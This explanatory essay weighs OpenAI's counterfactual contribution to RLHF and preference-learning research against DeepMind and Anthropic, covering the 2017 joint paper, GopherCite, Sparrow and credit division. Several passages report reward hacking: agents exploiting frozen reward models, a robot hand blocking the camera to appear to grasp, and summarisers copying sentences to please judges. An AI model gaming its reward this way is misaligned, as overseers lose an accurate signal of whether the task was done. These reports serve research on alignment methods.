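# How researcher movement between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic complicates estimates of OpenAI's contribution to AI safety

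## What is OpenAI's counterfactual contribution, and why compare it with other labs?

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic build large AI models and publish research on AI safety, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend without causing serious harm. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the oldest of the three, in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another Google research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 and became widely known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. People who had recently left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021.

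In 2022 all three labs published work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF is a natural place to look for OpenAI's contribution to AI safety research, because OpenAI staff did much of the early work on it and the other two labs seem to offer a ready comparison. If DeepMind and Anthropic reached the same point soon afterwards, OpenAI apparently brought the work forward by only a little, assuming the other labs got there without its help.

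### Preference learning and RLHF

RLHF is a form of preference learning, which means training a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Researchers turned to it because much of what people want from a program is easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, most readers can pick the better of two summaries of a news article, even though nobody has a formula for a good one.

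The procedure starts from a language model, a network that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Then:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the one they prefer. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
2. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. The developers train the language model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

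In the usual version of step 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

A reward model only approximates the preferences of the people whose choices it predicts, and a language model trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well but that nobody likes. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this combination of a proxy reward and a limit on drift as the core of the method. Many developers first use supervised fine-tuning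 to train the model to imitate good example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that brought RLHF to general instructions from users.

In 2026 RLHF is one of several methods for training a model after its first pass over text. Lambert describes a field that grew up around RLHF and has since widened to include other methods. Much of the newer reinforcement learning needs no human judge, because the reward comes from a check, such as whether a program passes its tests. But the labs still collect human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists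 human-preference data among the training material for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

It is less clear how much of a current model's good behaviour comes from RLHF. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant properties its interpretability researchers examined in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the researchers, who warn against extending it to other model families. It affects estimates of how much was gained by having RLHF earlier, but not estimates of how much earlier it arrived.

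### A difference between two histories

OpenAI's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had OpenAI not existed. Estimating it requires assumptions about what its staff would have done instead. They might have worked at DeepMind, a university, or a company that was never founded in reality, and some of them would presumably have had the same ideas.

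For most research, OpenAI's counterfactual contribution is the amount of time by which it brought a result forward. If a result appeared on date T and would have appeared on date T′ without OpenAI, the contribution is T′ − T. In a busy field, more than one group could usually have discovered a good idea, and this seems true of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier experiments, the first from 2016 and many from outside OpenAI, that had already used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story generation.

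Paul Christiano takes this view of his own work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021, and he wrote in the essay's comments that it "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He claimed that the early work let people start on the next problem sooner. When a commenter credited ChatGPT, and through it RLHF, with some ten billion dollars of extra investment in AI, Christiano replied that it would be more reasonable to ask how many dollars had been brought forward, and by how long. He called replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work, "a huge correction term".

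However, Christiano also recalls that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. If that was the general opinion, "sooner or later" might have meant years before someone else tried. The commenter went further and doubted that the work was bound to happen on any timescale that mattered, since so few labs had built their own RLHF systems by the time ChatGPT came out.

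Without OpenAI, the world might also have ended up with something worse, rather than the same thing later. Christiano thought that if people had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder tricks worked just as well. He counted pushing developers towards a cleaner and more flexible method as a benefit of the early work. The obvious substitute is supervised fine-tuning on good conversations. Christiano expected it to do nearly as well for a product like ChatGPT, while the commenter expected it to fail badly at keeping a chatbot from misbehaving. T′ − T therefore does not capture OpenAI's whole contribution, but it is the part that outsiders have some hope of measuring. The value of each month gained depends on how researchers used it.

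The counterfactual contributions of several parties need not add up to the whole, so they are not shares of the credit. Another commenter on Christiano's essay gives the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started the company without the other. Each founder's counterfactual contribution is therefore the entire company, and the two contributions add up to twice what exists. Similarly, OpenAI and DeepMind could both have large counterfactual contributions to a method that neither would have developed alone.

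### The dates in 2022

Nobody can observe T′, so the standard approach is to estimate it using a control, here a lab or line of research that stands in for the world without OpenAI. Drug trials use patients who receive a placebo in the same way, to estimate how the treated patients would have fared without the drug. A control has to resemble the thing it is compared with, and it must not have been affected by the treatment, which in this case is OpenAI's influence. If DeepMind meets both conditions, the date it reached a comparable result can serve as an estimate of T′, and the lead time between the labs can serve as an estimate of OpenAI's contribution.

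The calculation is easy for the three best-known papers of 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, appeared on 4 March. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described Anthropic's assistant on 12 April. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) presented Sparrow, DeepMind's counterpart, on 28 September. Read naively, these dates put OpenAI 39 days ahead of Anthropic and 208 days ahead of DeepMind.

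These figures change considerably depending on which events are compared. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a post of 27 January, announced the InstructGPT models before their paper appeared. It said they were now the default for the company's paying customers and had been in beta for more than a year, with an earlier version deployed in January 2021. Google DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) announced Sparrow only six days before the Sparrow paper.

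DeepMind had used RLHF on a large language model before Sparrow. On 21 March 2022, 17 days after the InstructGPT paper, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) introduced GopherCite, a question-answering system with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). DeepMind trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and then applied reinforcement learning, which for this comparison is RLHF. Counting GopherCite, DeepMind was three weeks ahead of Anthropic.

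| Starting point for OpenAI | Lead over GopherCite (DeepMind) | Lead over Anthropic's assistant | Lead over the Sparrow paper (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First InstructGPT version in use, January 2021 | about 14 months | about 15 months | about 20 months |
| Public announcement, 27 January 2022 | 53 days | 75 days | 244 days |
| Paper, 4 March 2022 | 17 days | 39 days | 208 days |

Some of these entries deserve less weight than others. The top row is the most impressive but probably the least relevant, because Ouyang and colleagues explain that the early version on OpenAI's test page was trained only by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, without RLHF.

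In another way, the 17-day gap understates OpenAI's lead. GopherCite answers factual questions with quotations from web pages, and its closest OpenAI counterpart is WebGPT, which also searched the web and learned from human preferences. OpenAI published WebGPT in 2021, at least eleven weeks before GopherCite. For readers more interested in the technique than in any one use of it, the comparison starts with OpenAI's first experiments with RLHF on language models in 2019. Menick and colleagues say they followed that work in training GopherCite. Measured from then, OpenAI's lead over DeepMind exceeds two years.

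The 39-day gap to Anthropic is too short to infer much from. OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper 36 days after announcing the model, so the gap could come down to who writes up faster. Bai and colleagues also describe successive rounds of data collection, and in the last round they retrained their models about once a week on new human choices. They probably could not have done all of that after the InstructGPT paper came out, so Anthropic was evidently working on its assistant while OpenAI was finishing InstructGPT.

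Near-simultaneous results are normally good evidence that neither group was essential. If two unconnected groups solve a problem within six weeks of each other, losing one of them would have delayed the solution by about six weeks. A reader who knew only the dates would conclude that OpenAI contributed little to this stage of preference learning.

### Former colleagues

The groups were connected, though, because the people behind the three papers had been colleagues. Amanda Askell co-wrote both OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and the Anthropic paper, and a footnote in the former gives Anthropic as her new employer. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who also co-wrote the Anthropic paper, had written a founding paper on RLHF in 2017 with Christiano, Legg of DeepMind, and Jan Leike, who later co-led the InstructGPT team. Amodei was Christiano's manager at OpenAI at the time. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author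 of GopherCite and the last-named author on Sparrow, joined OpenAI in mid-2017. According to Christiano, Irving started the larger team there in 2018 that brought RLHF to language models. The commenter who argued with Christiano about replaceability refused to count Anthropic as evidence for this reason, since it was to a large extent "the same employees", and asked for examples of RLHF teams elsewhere that had not grown out of Christiano's own.

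Researchers' moves between labs confound the comparison in the loose sense that they make it misleading. There is also something like a confounder in the strict sense, which is a common cause of both the thing being judged and the outcome. All three labs drew staff from a fairly small circle of researchers who worried about advanced AI and thought human judgement was the way to steer it. Christiano was writing about the approach in 2015, before he worked full-time at OpenAI. The circle's interests help to explain both why OpenAI worked on preference learning and why preference learning prospered in general. An observer who overlooks the circle will credit OpenAI with work that these researchers might have done elsewhere.

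Most of the difficulty comes instead from what statisticians call interference, meaning that OpenAI affected the labs that serve as the control. Suppose a farmer fertilises one field but not the next, and rain washes some of the fertiliser across. Even if the two fields had identical soil, so that nothing confounds the comparison, the second field no longer shows how crops grow without fertiliser. Irving worked at OpenAI before he worked on GopherCite and Sparrow at DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI before they started the company. They took with them whatever they had learned, built or decided at OpenAI, so the later dates at DeepMind and Anthropic are partly a result of OpenAI's existence.

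Confounding and interference call for different remedies. An analyst can in principle deal with a confound by holding it fixed, for instance by comparing labs that drew equally on the same circle. But even if DeepMind had closely matched OpenAI in talent, money and outlook, OpenAI's existence could still have affected Sparrow's date. To deal with this interference, the analyst has to find a control that OpenAI did not influence or estimate how far OpenAI shifted the control's date.

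Labs also influenced each other through published papers, as well as through staff moves. Menick and colleagues took their training method from three papers on which OpenAI staff had worked, and Bai and colleagues used a dataset released by OpenAI of human choices between summaries. In the other direction, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI took their description of a good model, "helpful, honest, and harmless", from a 2021 Anthropic paper, so InstructGPT was not purely OpenAI's work either.

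But a paper's influence can be traced through citations, and papers reach every lab at about the same time. An experienced researcher's contribution to a new employer is harder to trace. Christiano recalls that the first language-model project at OpenAI required a lot of new infrastructure, and he lists the practical skill of turning such ideas into working systems among its benefits. Citations don't record that skill, and so few people had it that a single job change could plausibly shift when a lab reached a result by months.

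## Who deserves credit for the 2017 paper that OpenAI and DeepMind wrote together?

Staff of OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the founding paper of preference learning together, so the two labs were sharing practical experience of the method before Irving or Leike changed employer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Both labs deserve credit. OpenAI's share is probably larger, since the project seems to have started with Christiano there, but nobody can put a reliable number on it. Even with a perfectly fair split, we still wouldn't know how long the result would have taken without OpenAI.

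### How the method works

In most reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, such as a game's score. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train an agent (a program that acts in some environment) on tasks for which nobody could easily write a reward. Imitation would not always help, because nobody can demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Having a person score everything the agent did was impractical, because agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. So the researchers trained a reward model on a small number of human judgements and used it to score the rest of the agent's behaviour.

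Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and its new scores go back to the agent.

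The reward model's scores become predicted choices through the same formula that RLHF later used for pairs of answers, except that a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. If the two clips have totals R₁ and R₂, then:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Elo ratings in chess work the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one of them beats the other. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

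loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons, and μ₁ and μ₂ record the person's answer: 1 and 0 if they preferred clip 1, 0 and 1 if they preferred clip 2, and 0.5 each for a tie. The researchers discarded pairs the person could not compare. If the reward model scores one clip two points higher, it predicts an 88% chance that the person will prefer that clip. The comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the person does prefer it and about 2.13 if they prefer the other, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

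The researchers modified this scheme to assume that one answer in ten was random, because people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the choice is. As a result, no predicted probability can go above 95%. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the data and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

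### What the experiments found

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to score its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents that learned from 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents with access to the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated answers, which followed the true reward, to equally efficient, except on one task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were better. The instructions for that task had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved a useful hint.

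Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agents learned a good deal on most of them but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Qbert, agents with human feedback never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, they outperformed the standard algorithm, which rarely overtakes a car by chance and so has little to learn from, because the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system did not work at all on Qbert and Breakout. The paper reports a better result for Breakout, where agents with simulated feedback improved substantially but did not match ordinary training.

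The best-known result is a backflip, for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after a person spent less than an hour making 900 comparisons. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that its staff also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand and got a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent playing Enduro learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars instead of passing them.

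People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. In the conference proceedings, Christiano and colleagues put the figure at about 0.1%. They also estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Academic researchers had already learned rewards from human preferences in much simpler settings, so the credit at stake is for showing that the approach was affordable with modern reinforcement learning. Most of the researchers Christiano talked to had doubted that it would be.

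The evidence was good enough for that purpose, though it has gaps. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, whereas the other results are averages over three or five runs. The researchers, rather than outside contractors, gave the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours, and for two of the standard robot tasks. Their feedback may well have been more useful than contractors' feedback because they knew how the algorithm learns.

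The method also failed in ways that later teams had to learn to handle. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the ball went back and forth indefinitely. OpenAI described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it was holding the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to help the judges see depth.

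### How the collaboration began

The paper lists Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg at DeepMind. Tom Brown appears with a personal email address and no employer. The conference version lists Brown at Google Brain, then a separate research group from DeepMind, with a footnote saying he did the work while at OpenAI. Leike and colleagues also place him at OpenAI. The correct count is therefore three authors from each lab, but because Brown had moved, someone who compiled a database from the conference version could easily record two from OpenAI and four from Google's research groups.

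Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gives the fullest account of how the project started. He had been writing about the idea since 2015, and at OpenAI he thought it was a valuable project. He considered using only simulated feedback, which would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of comparisons. Amodei persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more compelling. This advice mattered because a simulated judge needs an existing reward to follow, so a paper without human judges could not have included the backflip.

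Christiano told TIME that two earlier lines of thought led to the project. He had long considered what a plausible solution to alignment would look like, and learning from human feedback stood out as a natural early step. Other people, especially in robotics, had been working on how to learn rewards for tasks that are hard to specify. The team chose games and simulated robots because deep reinforcement learning worked best there.

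Much of the design also appears in *Efficient feedback*, an Arbital essay that is probably one of Christiano's early posts. *Efficient feedback* proposes training an evaluator to predict people's ratings of a system's answers, and using the evaluator to train the system while both keep learning. It also gives a reason to prefer comparisons to absolute scores, which would need constant adjustment as the system improved. When Christiano and colleagues tested both in 2017, comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari. If the essay does date from 2015, Christiano brought the central idea with him and OpenAI supplied the colleagues, engineering and salary that turned it into a working system, so credit for Christiano would not automatically be credit for OpenAI.

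Less information is available about DeepMind's role. DeepMind announced the paper on 12 June 2017, and OpenAI followed a day later. Both labs presented it as the start of a longer collaboration, but neither said who had proposed working together or who had done which part of the work. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike said that the labs had only just begun to collaborate on technical safety, that follow-up work was under way, and that he wanted them to work together more closely. He called the paper a small step in a direction that few people had explored.

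Leike had his own reasons to be interested. In 2016 he co-wrote a workshop paper on a closely related problem, *Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost*, which the 2017 paper cites. There was also a personal connection between the labs. Legg told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and that they had talked on and off about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of mental tasks people can. He was not discussing the 2017 paper, so their acquaintance makes the collaboration less surprising but doesn't explain how it came about.

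Christiano mentions nobody at DeepMind when he describes how the project started. This is some reason to think that it began at OpenAI and that DeepMind's researchers joined later, although he was explaining his own involvement and had no need to list everyone. The author order also supports this, since Christiano is listed first and Leike second, and the first author on a machine-learning paper has usually done the most work.

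DeepMind also contributed through its earlier published work. Its researchers had made Atari games a standard test for reinforcement learning and had invented the algorithm that the 2017 team used to play them. OpenAI could have used both without help from Leike, Martic or Legg. This earlier work therefore counts as a DeepMind contribution to the field, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's staff were needed for this paper.

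### The follow-up of 2018

The follow-up that Leike had mentioned appeared in November 2018, and this time DeepMind led. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike et al., 2018) had four authors from DeepMind, including the first author, Borja Ibarz, and two from OpenAI, Irving and Amodei. The team set out to fix two weaknesses of the earlier method. A comparison carries very little information, so a person can convey only a few hundred bits an hour, and an agent that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing.

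Their remedy was to start with demonstrations. A human expert played each game, and the agent learned to imitate the expert before the cycle of comparisons began. They tested this on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons each. In most experiments, a program that followed the game's score replaced the human judge, which let the researchers run many more experiments.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven games and outplayed humans in two, Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Private Eye, though, adding comparisons made the agent much worse than imitation alone unless the researchers also used the demonstrations as examples of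 preferred behaviour.

Real judges did clearly worse than the simulated one in three games. They tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers called "reward pits", in which the agent repeated a fruitless behaviour because the reward model kept scoring it highly.

Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents on frozen reward models from successful runs. In three of the games, the new agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward climbed while their actual score collapsed. The team found that such failures lasted only when the reward model was frozen, because in normal training a person could rate the bad behaviour poorly soon after it appeared. The Pong agent of 2017 had gone wrong for much the same reason, and Leike had described the problem to Wiblin and Harris months before the second paper came out. By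 then, both labs had this practical knowledge.

Christiano had meanwhile turned to language. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype with an older kind of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a proper version in the first half of 2018, but later judged that schedule too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. So for a while DeepMind led on games and OpenAI on text.

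The joint papers themselves make it hard to use DeepMind as a control. By the end of 2018, at least five people at DeepMind had worked on training agents from human preferences, all of them on papers written with OpenAI staff. OpenAI was therefore influencing DeepMind's work on preference learning by 2017, before Irving moved there.

### Dividing the credit

The lead-time method doesn't help divide credit for the 2017 paper, because the two labs published the result together and OpenAI's lead is therefore zero. The 2017 paper has three authors from each lab, and the second paper has four from DeepMind and two from OpenAI. But author lists don't show how much the work depended on each person.

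A better approach is to ask what each lab would have achieved alone. Suppose the 2017 paper is worth 1, OpenAI alone would have produced something worth 0.4 (perhaps a version with only simulated feedback), and DeepMind alone would have produced something worth 0.3. Without OpenAI, the value falls from 1 to 0.3, so OpenAI's counterfactual contribution is 0.7. DeepMind's is 0.6, since OpenAI alone would have produced 0.4. All these numbers are invented.

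The two contributions add up to 1.3, so, like those of the two co-founders, they cannot serve as shares. The extra 0.3 is the part that needed both labs, which is counted once in each lab's contribution. Christiano raised this problem in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, objecting that the effects another commenter attributed to OpenAI, Google, various models and so on would add up to far more than there was to explain. He later acknowledged that the sizes of separate effects need not sum to 100%.

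The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, does produce shares. To calculate it, imagine the participants joining one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over all the orders in which they could have joined. Two labs can join in only two orders:

| Order of joining | OpenAI adds | DeepMind adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, then DeepMind | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
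| DeepMind, then OpenAI | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

Each lab gets what it could have done alone plus half of the 0.3 that required both. This is a reasonable way to share a prize, but someone has to estimate what each lab could have done alone, and the history constrains those estimates only loosely. OpenAI had the lead author and a plan, and its own team later applied the method to language models, so its 0.4 may be far too low. DeepMind had a safety team, an interested researcher in Leike and excellent tools. Its staff led the second paper, but they built directly on the first and had help from two OpenAI researchers, so we can't tell from that paper what DeepMind would have managed by itself.

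The answer also depends on whether credit is divided among people or labs. Suppose, implausibly, that the second paper would have been worthless if any one of its six authors had been missing. Dividing credit among people gives each author a sixth, so DeepMind's four authors get two thirds and OpenAI's two get one third. Dividing it among labs gives each lab half, because both were equally indispensable. No fact about the research settles which division is right. For a history of preference learning, people are probably the better unit, because Christiano brought his ideas with him and would have taken them to another employer.

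### Why fair credit does not answer the counterfactual question

Changing one of the invented numbers can change OpenAI's Shapley value without changing its counterfactual contribution. If OpenAI alone could have produced 0.9 of the 2017 result instead of 0.4, and DeepMind alone still 0.3, OpenAI's Shapley value would rise from 0.55 to 0.8, as it should, because OpenAI could have done more of the work alone. Its counterfactual contribution would stay at 0.7, because that depends only on what DeepMind could have produced without it. DeepMind's counterfactual contribution would fall to 0.1. The two counterfactual contributions would then add up to 0.8, less than the whole paper, because the labs could largely have done the same work.

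The figure of 0.7 is too simple, because it assumes that Christiano, Amodei and Brown would have contributed nothing if they had worked elsewhere. Legg, whose career covers most of this period, told Patel that he finds such counterfactuals very hard to reason about. He guessed that DeepMind may have sped up AI progress a bit, but that many of the same things would have happened before too long, since good ideas are often "in the air" and researchers about to publish often find that someone else has a similar result.

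If that was true of learning from human preferences, and the OpenAI authors and others would together have brought the value of the work to 0.8 by the same date without OpenAI, then OpenAI's counterfactual contribution would be 0.2. Its share of the credit for the actual paper would still be 0.55 on the original numbers.

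## How independent was DeepMind's work after Geoffrey Irving joined from OpenAI?

DeepMind's work on language models under Irving depended too heavily on OpenAI to show what would have happened without OpenAI. Irving brought a research plan he had developed there, and the teams behind GopherCite and Sparrow used methods that OpenAI staff had published. DeepMind supplied the underlying models, nearly all the people and some of Sparrow's most distinctive ideas. Without Irving, DeepMind would probably still have trained a chatbot on human feedback, but later and partly by following OpenAI's papers.

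### From Google Brain to DeepMind

Irving came to AI safety from other parts of computing. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* mentions work on computational physics and geometry for employers including Pixar, then a project at Google Brain on proving theorems with neural networks. His own list of papers on naml.us includes nothing on learning from human preferences from before he joined OpenAI in mid-2017. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Irving recalled that he started thinking about safety in detail just as he began working with new colleagues, and that he "definitely learned a ton from them". He had hardly formed his own views before he spent months talking to Christiano. Irving brought skills of his own, but much of what he later took to DeepMind probably came from OpenAI.

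Irving says in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment team at DeepMind. He moved around the end of 2019. He was still presenting the Reflection team's work on 24 April that year, in *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019). *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists him as one of four main researchers on a study the team ran in the second half of 2019. The exact month of his move is uncertain because he could have left before the study ended. Either way, he had been at DeepMind for about two years when GopherCite appeared in March 2022.

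### What Irving worked on at OpenAI

Irving's main idea was debate, which he and his colleagues published in 2018. It addresses a weakness of learning from human judgements: people may not be able to tell whether an answer is good once AI systems know much more than they do. Irving proposed that AI systems should help people judge other AI systems:

1. A person asks a question, and two AI agents take turns to argue about the answer, one sentence at a time.
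2. After 20 to 100 sentences, the person decides which agent said the most true and useful things.
3. The winner gets one point and the loser gets minus one, and both agents train on the result.

The hope is that a judge who could never have found a flaw in an argument can still recognise it when the other agent points it out. Irving supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need. By watching a debate between perfect players, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking could settle any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, however long the computer took. Theorists call this class PSPACE and believe it is far larger than what the judge could settle alone. Real judges make mistakes, though. Irving thought debate would work only above some threshold of human reasoning ability, but he described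 this view as mostly an educated guess.

Irving wanted to move preference learning from games to text because debate needs models that can argue in ordinary language. His team's first results came in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues). The team trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a book passage cheerfully, continuing one with vivid description, summarising news articles and summarising Reddit posts.

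For each text, a person picked the best of four outputs, so the reward model used a four-way version of the formula for pairs:

P(output b chosen) = e^r(b) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4))

An output that scores one point more than three equal rivals has a 48% chance. The language model then trained on this score minus the usual penalty for drift:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability the model now gives an output, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. β was 0.1 for news summaries, so an output that had become 20 times as likely lost about 0.3 points.

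The method worked well for style. After 5,000 human choices per task, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. For summaries, a model trained on 60,000 choices beat human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. But it did this mostly by copying whole sentences from the source, which it did in 71% of cases on Reddit and 98% on news. Using the first three sentences of the text as the summary did slightly better than the model.

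Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the judges were rewarding copied sentences as a shortcut, because copying is quick to check and copied sentences are usually accurate. The model had learned what the judges rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. The team had also collected judgements continuously while the model trained, which made it hard to catch bad judges in time. They recommended collecting judgements in batches and training both models after each batch.

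### GopherCite

Irving told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he, Christiano and Amodei had turned to language at OpenAI to test their safety ideas, and that he had "carried that forward at DeepMind". DeepMind's GopherCite came partly from what he learned from OpenAI's work on summaries. OpenAI had chosen summaries because a judge seemed to need only the article and the summary, but Irving later concluded that a good summary often draws on outside knowledge, for example to explain jargon or convert a currency. He wanted a system that people could ask about anything and that would look up the evidence.

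GopherCite was also meant to be a component of a future debate system. In a debate, every chain of argument has to end in something the judge can check, and few facts are known to everyone. Quotations from web pages let the judge check many more facts.

GopherCite searches Google for the user's question, reads the pages it finds, and writes several candidate answers, each with a quotation. The software can force each quotation to match its source exactly. A reward model then picks the best candidate. Menick and colleagues asked people whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of 115 short factual questions and on 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. When it declined to answer the third of questions its reward model scored lowest, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

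Human judgements clearly helped, but reinforcement learning helped less consistently. On the factual questions, the best system used only supervised fine-tuning and a reward model to select from 64 candidate answers. The version with reinforcement learning scored lower, at 75%. On the explanations, reinforcement learning did better, by 67% to 58%. With so few questions, either gap could be largely chance. GopherCite was also no more truthful on a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, since web pages can support false answers too.

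Some details of the project match the advice from Irving's old team. Menick and colleagues went through six rounds of collecting judgements and retraining, and trained only on judgements from people who had agreed with the researchers often enough in a test. But this doesn't prove that these choices came from Irving's experience, because anyone at DeepMind could have read the same advice. OpenAI had also released code for a small version of its system, along with some of the human judgements.

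### Sparrow

Sparrow extended GopherCite from single questions to conversations. It used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model a quarter the size of GopherCite. Its main innovation was replacing a general idea of good behaviour with 23 short rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings.

Glaese and colleagues asked people to pick the best of several replies in some conversations, and in others to try to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule and record whether it had. The researchers trained preference reward models on the choices and a separate rule reward model on the attacks, to estimate the chance that a conversation breaks a given rule. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined the preference score with the average score across the rules, plus small rewards for valid and concise replies.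 Sparrow also generated new training conversations by playing both user and assistant.

At the end of training, Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies, four with evidence from the web and four without, and the reward models selected one. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, people found the answer plausible and the evidence sufficient 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Google DeepMind reported that the original model had broken rules about three times as often. But the attacks covered only 18 of the 23 rules, and Sparrow did not improve on the rules against stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect the people who carried out the attacks.

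Splitting harm into specific rules had measurable advantages. People judging the same conversations agreed more about whether a specific rule had been broken (0.53) than about whether the conversation was harmful in general (0.37), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A reward model that evaluated the rules one at a time also detected violations better than one trained on a single category of harm. This part of Sparrow went beyond what OpenAI and Anthropic had published.

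### Where Sparrow's ideas came from

OpenAI could have influenced Sparrow through Irving or through its papers, and other parts of the project had their origins at DeepMind. The citations in the Sparrow paper make it possible to separate some of these influences:

| Part of Sparrow | Main source |
|---|---|
| Underlying language model | DeepMind's Chinchilla |
| Preference reward model | OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, and GopherCite |
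| Repeated rounds of judgements and retraining | OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries |
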